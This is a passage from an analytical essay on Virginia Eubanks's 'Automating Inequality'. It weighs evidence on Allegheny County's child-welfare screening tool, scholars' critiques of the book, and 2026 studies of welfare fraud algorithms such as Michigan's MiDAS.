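The county objected to Eubanks's claim that the tool targets poor families. She answered by quoting Erin Dalton, who ran the county's data office: "We definitely oversample the poor." Dalton had added that the data could still help protect children. Both sides have a point. The tool scores only people whom somebody has reported, so the county does not use it to look for poor families. Once a report comes in, though, the county knows far more about people who are poor than about those who are not.

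Eubanks and the county also disagreed about how public benefits affect a score. According to the county, receiving benefits is associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families, compared with similar families who don't receive them. Eubanks concluded that using public services raises the score for the other 55 percent. That doesn't quite follow, because some of those families may see no change, and neither percentage measures how big the changes are. The county had published the list of variables without their weights, and it and its contractors had refused Eubanks's request for the weights. She was right to complain, because the county was relying on a claim that nobody else could test.

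Eubanks had written that a high enough score "automatically triggers an investigation," which the county called false. In her view, a process is automatic if it goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. The county's own language supported her, since it called the top scores "mandatory screen-ins" and wrote on its web page that such allegations "must be investigated." But "by default" would have been more accurate than "automatically," because supervisors stopped many of these investigations. Staff investigated only 63 percent of the "mandatory" reports in the first year, and Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives 61 percent for the two years to November 2018.

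Eubanks treated these overrides as mistakes by the tool. She wrote that the county had acknowledged that 30 percent of the highest-risk cases were "thrown out as baseless," and she called this an unacceptably high rate of error. In its list of questions and answers, the county wrote that more than 30 percent of these children "were screened out by the intake manager." Managers make that decision before anybody has investigated the family. A manager may overrule a score that was right, so the 30 percent is not an error rate. To calculate one, researchers would have to find out what later happened to those children.

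Her call for better figures on accuracy was better supported. A *New York Times Magazine* article had called the tool 90 percent accurate. The county's later figure was 70 percent, which corrected an earlier one that was too high. The 70 percent figure means that if one child later goes into foster care and another does not, the model ranks the child who goes into care higher about 70 percent of the time.

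### The evaluations and the audit

The county paid two Stanford researchers for an outside evaluation. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 reported after. The tool did not increase the share of children investigated. More of the investigated children needed further attention, meaning the investigator opened a case or somebody reported the child again within two months. Investigators never see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

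Children whom staff had screened out were just as likely as before to be reported again, and screeners showed no sign of becoming more consistent. But the racial gap in opened cases narrowed, largely because the county opened more cases on white children.

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) studied the racial gap in investigations using 79,725 reports, from 2010 to September 2019, that staff were free to decline. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had built the tool under contract to the county, which they disclosed in an earlier version of the study. Before the tool was introduced, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report if it involved a Black child. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with the same risk score, the gap was 6.4 points before the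 tool and fell by 3.1 points.

For removals, they used abuse reports, which the county always investigates, as a comparison group. The racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or about half, though this estimate is only weakly significant. In the earlier version, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) also found that the overall gap in investigations dropped sharply when the tool arrived and then widened again, although the improvement lasted among the reports with the highest scores.

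The county has presented this evidence too favorably. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), which summarizes a second Stanford study, lists the Rittenhouse research among "other independent studies," although two of the three Rittenhouse researchers built the tool. A table shows the tool eliminating 100 percent of the racial gap in removals, but the figure lacks the asterisk that marks a statistically significant result. Most of the "after" period also fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. However, the study did find that removals declined overall after the tool was introduced, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tool made the system more punitive.

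Samant, Shemtov and colleagues (2023) audited the tool's design in *The Devil is in the Details*, a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. According to the ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*, they found that the tool could rate a household as higher risk if a disabled person lived there. They also found other ways to build the model, or to show its results, that might discriminate less without any meaningful loss of accuracy. If so, the county cannot defend the existing design by saying that accuracy requires it. The auditors asked the county and the designers for comments and got no reply.

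The MacArthur Foundation notes that the audit also criticized "risk by association" and the lack of any way to amend past data. The county's screeners had similar worries about old records. In a 2017 survey, nearly three-quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and some complained that the tool could not detect when a family's situation was improving.

None of these evaluations really tests poverty profiling. They mostly compare Black and white children, and a tool could narrow the racial gap while widening the gap between families who use public services and families who pay for private ones. Comparing reports with the same risk score doesn't help either, because Eubanks argues that the score itself is unfair to the poor. A proper test would need information on families who use private services, which the county lacks.

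Allegheny County is still her best case for "profile," since the county concedes that its data overrepresent poor people. It also fits "police" in a broad sense, because a high score makes an investigator more likely to visit the home and question teachers and relatives. The evidence for "punish" is the weakest of the three.

### The tool since 2018

The county replaced the first version of the model in late 2018, changing the outcome it predicted, its data sources and its display. A third version was in place by July 2019. The model now predicts whether a judge will order a child's removal within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), so it no longer uses the repeat-report proxy that Eubanks criticized.

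Screeners now see a message instead of a number in the most clear-cut cases. A score above 17 in a home with a child aged 16 or under brings up a "High Risk Protocol" message, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A low score in a home without young children brings up a "Low Risk Protocol" message that recommends not investigating. Staff can override that recommendation without approval, so it is still easier to investigate a low-scoring family than to decide against investigating a high-scoring one.

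The tool was still in use in October 2026, and the county has helped other places that are considering similar ones. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says on its current web page that the score estimates "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years." That is misleading, because the model predicts removal by a court, and a child can be harmed without being removed. Families cannot easily question the score, because neither they nor their lawyers were allowed to know it, according to an Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center.

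## How have scholars used and disputed the term?

Allegheny County could let families see and question their risk scores without changing the model, because the secrecy is a policy. Within weeks of the publication of *Automating Inequality*, reviewers began arguing about how many of the other harms it describes also result from policy.

### Technology or policy

Peter C. Baker objected in Pacific Standard's *How America Uses Digital Tools to Punish Its Poor* (February 2018) that Indiana's software was "window dressing" for cuts, hardly more advanced than a ticket dispenser full of slips marked "NO." Baker writes that the state's governor had opposed public assistance for decades, and that the contract with IBM "all but required" the company to approve fewer applications. Baker thinks the real trouble in Los Angeles is the shortage of housing. Baker sees something new only in Allegheny County,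 because a central database there can turn a family's past requests for help into grounds for suspicion.

Baker is right about Los Angeles, but the comparison to a ticket dispenser fits Indiana poorly. Wu and Meyer found that enrollment fell in the counties with IBM's system relative to those without it. All the counties had the same governor, so the governor's dislike of welfare cannot by itself explain the difference. But the counties with IBM's system got the software and the call centers and lost their personal caseworkers at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the damage the software did.

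Baker overstates the case on Allegheny County, writing that asking the state for any kind of help "automatically bumps up" a family's score. According to the county's figures, this is untrue of many families.

Stephanie Wykstra complains in Issues in Science and Technology that Eubanks spends little time separating the effects of human decisions from those of technology. This makes it hard to know what would change Eubanks's mind. Although Allegheny County took care with its system, Eubanks told Adler-Bell that it was "one of the most dangerous things I've ever seen." Wykstra asks whether any evidence could show that the tool is fairer and more accurate than screeners working alone, or whether Eubanks rejects every algorithm at the screening stage. She finds no clear answer in the chapter.

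Wykstra's own reading is that Eubanks means technology can't make things much better while the policies stay stingy and punitive, not really that it made things worse. This fits the Los Angeles chapter well, but not Eubanks's statement that access to benefits dropped almost as soon as the computers arrived. There she is plainly claiming that the computers made things worse.

Fourcade also asks whether automation is "the real culprit." Her example is Sophie Stipes, a child with cerebral palsy in Indiana whose family got a letter saying that her Medicaid would stop because they had failed to cooperate. Fourcade doubts this could have happened in a country that treats health care as a universal right. She argues that when a benefit goes to everyone, there is "no one to sort," and that agencies wanted algorithms because their programs already started from the assumption that most people should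 be left out.

Fourcade's argument works better for health insurance than for child protection. Even in a country with generous welfare, someone has to decide which reports of neglect to investigate, so the dispute over the AFST would continue. Fourcade may still be right that decent support for families would reduce the number of children taken away because their parents can't provide for them.

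Fourcade's other criticism is that Eubanks neglects the economics of data, including what happened to poor people's records when Indiana canceled IBM's contract, who may reuse such records, and what they are worth. She draws a comparison with schools that accept free or cheap software and, in effect, give up information about their pupils in exchange. The omission matters particularly for the poorhouse comparison. The superintendent at Troy profited from the inmates' labor, and it would be useful to know whether software companies profit similarly from welfare recipients' data.

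### What Eubanks says the technology does

Some of this criticism targets a view that Eubanks rejects. At a New America event in February 2018, she said she saw nothing "inherent in this technology" that makes it "another boot on the neck of the poor." In a *Slate* interview quoted on her website, she called the tools "amplifiers" and said they were not really disrupters. American public assistance often aims to divert people from aid, judge their morals and punish them, so tools that grow out of it tend to do the same. Designers who started from the idea that everyone should get all the help they qualify for could build a different tool.

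Rose Afriyie, another speaker at the New America event, ran a service of that kind called mRelief. It lets people answer ten questions by text message or online, without giving their names, and tells them whether they qualify for assistance and how to apply.

Eubanks does think automation adds something new by moving discretion from caseworkers to the economists, data analysts and programmers who build the systems. She says it also gives officials "emotional distance" from decisions that would be too painful to make in person. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor who reviewed the book for Jotwell, describes the result as "plausible deniability," which lets better-off people believe that the system takes care of the worthy poor and that everyone else failed to fill in the forms.

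If the tools are amplifiers, the same policy should do more harm with the tool than without it. This was true in Indiana, at least when the tool came with call centers, but the evaluations in Allegheny County mostly suggest the opposite. Eubanks doesn't compare results with and without the tool in Los Angeles. The evidence on emotional distance is also mixed. Tushnet notes that Eubanks watched Allegheny screeners adjust their own risk estimates to match the model's, but supervisors there often overruled the model.

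The objection therefore holds against Eubanks's broadest causal claims, especially the one about the welfare rolls, but it is wrong if it means that the systems have no effect.

### Her remedies

Eubanks proposes that people who design these systems ask whether the tool increases the self-determination of poor and working people, and whether anyone would tolerate it if it were aimed at somebody else. She chose self-determination over privacy because privacy was "not even the fifth thing" people brought up in her interviews. They wanted to decide for themselves how to raise their children, how to spend their money and where to live.

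The two questions can have different answers for the same system. Coordinated entry in Los Angeles gave some people an apartment, and with it far more control over their lives. But its survey included questions about unprotected sex and thoughts of self-harm, which middle-class renters would not tolerate from a landlord.

Tushnet thinks the second question is too optimistic, because better-off people already put up with airport screening and a great deal of targeting by private companies. She suggests asking instead whether wealthier people can buy their way out, as travelers do when they pay for faster security lanes. This is a better test, and the AFST does badly on it, because a family that pays for private drug treatment keeps that treatment out of the county's database.

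Eubanks wants better design, but mostly she wants broader changes. She told CityLab that the old division between the impotent and the able poor had made public assistance "more of a moral thermometer than a floor." She wants a guaranteed minimum for everyone and cautiously supports a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every person. Fourcade points out that Eubanks says nothing about the taxes this would need, and adds that federalism and the legacy of slavery have made universal programs hard to build in the United States. Russell-Prywata, in a *Book Review* for the London School of Economics, also finds the treatment of jobs and basic income brief. Eubanks writes more about social movements that could change how Americans see poor people.

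The Los Angeles chapter partly supports her point. In Tushnet's summary, courts ruled that the police could not ban sleeping in public or seize and destroy homeless people's belongings. Tent cities then appeared where people with money and power could see them. Eubanks credits this visibility, more than any data, with getting the city to act.

### Prisons, computer science and human rights

Dorothy Roberts, a legal scholar, applied the argument to criminal justice in "Digitizing the Carceral State," her 2019 essay on the book in the *Harvard Law Review*. ("Carceral state" means the institutions that police, confine and supervise people.) In the extract on Eubanks's website, Roberts credits Eubanks with drawing attention to programs the public tends to see as "benevolent." She finds the same large-scale data collection, automated decisions and predictions in newer approaches to criminal justice.

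Roberts's comparison holds for the tools, but the institutions have different purposes. Courts and prisons punish people openly, while a welfare office's stated purpose is to help them, so a critic who accuses it of punishing people has more to prove.

In computer science, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, treat Eubanks's book as an example of computing as "synecdoche," a part that stands for the whole. They write that Eubanks is mainly concerned with poverty and uses algorithms to draw new attention to it. They say that many people who would never read a book about poverty policy will read a critique of the algorithms that administer it. They don't measure this, but the reviews listed on Eubanks's website make it plausible, since they include ones in *MIT Technology Review*, *Gizmodo* and the newsletter of the Society for Industrial and Applied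 Mathematics.

If they are right, Baker has mistaken a deliberate feature of the book for confusion. But Abebe and colleagues also warn that this approach can make computing a "scapegoat," a convenient target for anger about much older injustices. People may then focus on fixing the software instead of building housing. They acknowledge that software can sometimes help make the case for spending, noting that a 2016 homelessness strategy in Los Angeles drew on the coordinated entry system and that more money for low-income housing followed.

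In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*, written for the United Nations, Philip Alston (2019) uses a broader term than Eubanks's, "digital welfare state," for systems of social protection that rely increasingly on digital data and technology. He calls her book "pioneering work" and cites her on the scoring of families for child protection. He also comes very close to her second design question when he writes that governments impose conditions on welfare recipients "that would never be accepted" in programs for better-off people.

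Alston had also seen some of the evidence himself during an official visit to the United States in December 2017, a month before the book came out. He found an "Orwellian side" to coordinated entry in Los Angeles.

Alston's report covers far more of the world, with about 60 submissions from 34 countries, and it judges governments' actions against human rights law. His term, "digital welfare state", is also easier to apply fairly, because such a state can either respect people's rights or violate them. Alston asks governments to design systems with the people who will use them and always to keep a real non-digital alternative. He notes that 11.9 million people in the United Kingdom lacked the digital skills needed for everyday life in 2019.

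His examples also complicate Fourcade's hope that universal benefits would end the need to sort people, because a government still has to know who is claiming them. In 2019 Kenya told everyone over the age of six to register fingerprints and other biometric data to use government services. The High Court then temporarily made registration voluntary and barred the government from requiring it for services. A benefit for everyone can still exclude people whose fingerprints a machine can't read, a common problem after a lifetime of manual labor.

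### Outside the United States

Many authors abroad cite the book without testing its central idea. *Digital Social Policy* (Henman, 2022), an Australian article in the *Journal of Social Policy*, cites Eubanks for examples of automated eligibility checks and for Allegheny County's tool. These examples are part of a wider survey that also covers Australia's "robodebt" program, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, and a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud.

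Henman reports that Britain's pensions ministry had data-processing equipment by 1959 and that Australia began paying pensioners electronically in 1967. Neither case fits Eubanks's claim that welfare computing originated in a revolt against welfare rights. She makes that claim only about the United States, but the dates suggest that welfare agencies had ordinary administrative reasons to buy computers.

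Henman also offers an explanation that involves both technology and policy. Once government databases are linked, a ministry can make a benefit depend on behavior recorded elsewhere, for instance by withdrawing child benefit from parents whose children skip school or miss vaccinations. Politicians choose such a policy, but it would be very laborious to run on paper. Computers therefore make a new kind of control practical, rather than only amplifying an old one. Henman notes that writing the rules into software reduced officials' discretion but had the benefit of helping to clarify what people were entitled to.

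Research of this kind was still rare. Henman counted only 11 papers with "digital" in the title, abstract or keywords in the four leading social policy journals up to the end of 2021.

Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, comes closer to a test by comparing fraud-detection systems in Michigan, the Netherlands and Australia. She writes about fraud algorithms rather than the poorhouse analogy, but presents her findings as further evidence of what Eubanks described. Governments in all three places wrongly accused many people. Neither the Netherlands nor Australia went through the American backlash of the 1970s, so automated fraud detection can evidently do great harm to claimants without the history Eubanks recounts. Alston reports that even Sweden, a generous welfare state, had to withdraw a system for jobseekers in 2018 because as many as 15 percent of the system's decisions were probably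 wrong.

### Control and support in 2026

Eubanks has not published a revised definition, but other researchers have advanced the discussion. In 2022 she was still telling *El País Semanal* that technology gives people an excuse not to face social problems. Her website now leads with a newer book, *A Guide to Open Water Lifesaving*, in which she argues for better support for trauma survivors.

Michigan's fraud system, MiDAS, is central to both of the main studies from 2026. Gilman writes that it started in 2013 and in two years accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment insurance fraud with no human involved. The state demanded repayment with penalties of 400 percent. An audit later found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong, and by then more than a thousand of the accused had declared bankruptcy. Unemployment insurance is not means-tested, so the case supports Eubanks's expectation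 that such tools will reach people who don't think of themselves as poor.

Gilman also takes up Fourcade's question about money, arguing that vendors make large profits from promised savings that never appear. But she adds that criminals stole between $100 billion and $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, helped by online systems and leaked personal data. Agencies do need some defense against such theft, which makes it hard to see fraud control as only a pretext. Gilman wants agencies to replace the presumption of fraud with a "support-first" approach.

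Dedyaev (2026) argues in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that similar tools can also help people. He places Eubanks in a critical tradition, whose proponents see welfare algorithms as surveillance, and contrasts it with a managerial tradition, whose proponents see them as better service. He thinks both are partly right, because the same system combines support and control, and the balance between them shifts. To track these shifts, he scored six American systems at two or three points in time on six features, such as the quality of appeals and the role of human judgment.

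| System | What it is for | What Dedyaev found |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan | Detecting unemployment insurance fraud | Moved toward control; courts and legislators partly reversed it |
| New York State Department of Labor | Detecting unemployment insurance fraud | An emergency tool became permanent |
| HealthChoice Illinois | Assigning Medicaid recipients to health plans | Expanded to about 80 percent of recipients |
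| AFST, Allegheny County | Screening child-welfare reports | No change on the six features |
| Homelessness Prevention Unit, Los Angeles County | Finding people at risk of homelessness | No move toward control |
| Washington State | Supporting young people who leave foster care | Legislators twice strengthened support |

In his view, the most important feature is who is harmed when the system wrongly flags somebody. In Michigan, the person flagged faced a fraud charge and a penalty. The prevention unit in Los Angeles also uses a predictive model and data from several agencies, but when it makes a mistake, the county helps somebody who would have managed without help. Eubanks found homeless people in the same county disclosing private information for a place in a queue.

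Dedyaev also argues that systems shift toward control easily but shift back only with great effort. Officials can count savings within a budget year more easily than they can count prevented crises. New York's labor department said it had prevented more than $36 billion in fraud but could not document the figure for state auditors. In Michigan, one administrative decision started the automated accusations, but undoing them took nine years of lawsuits and new laws, and a $20 million settlement.

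Dedyaev's idea about who bears the consequences of errors is more convincing than the ratchet. Only three of the six systems moved toward control, and he chose all six for what they could show about his theory, so they can't establish that such movement is "routine." Washington's legislature strengthened support through two ordinary acts. Dedyaev also scored all the systems himself, and his six features miss some important changes. For example, they register no change in Allegheny County, although the county had stopped using repeat reports as a proxy outcome.

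He goes further still, suggesting that once the rules are in code and statute, routine administration can only become more restrictive. But the food stamp program grew enormously after 2000 while running on computerized systems. His best example of support is also provisional, since the main experimental results on the Los Angeles prevention unit have yet to appear.
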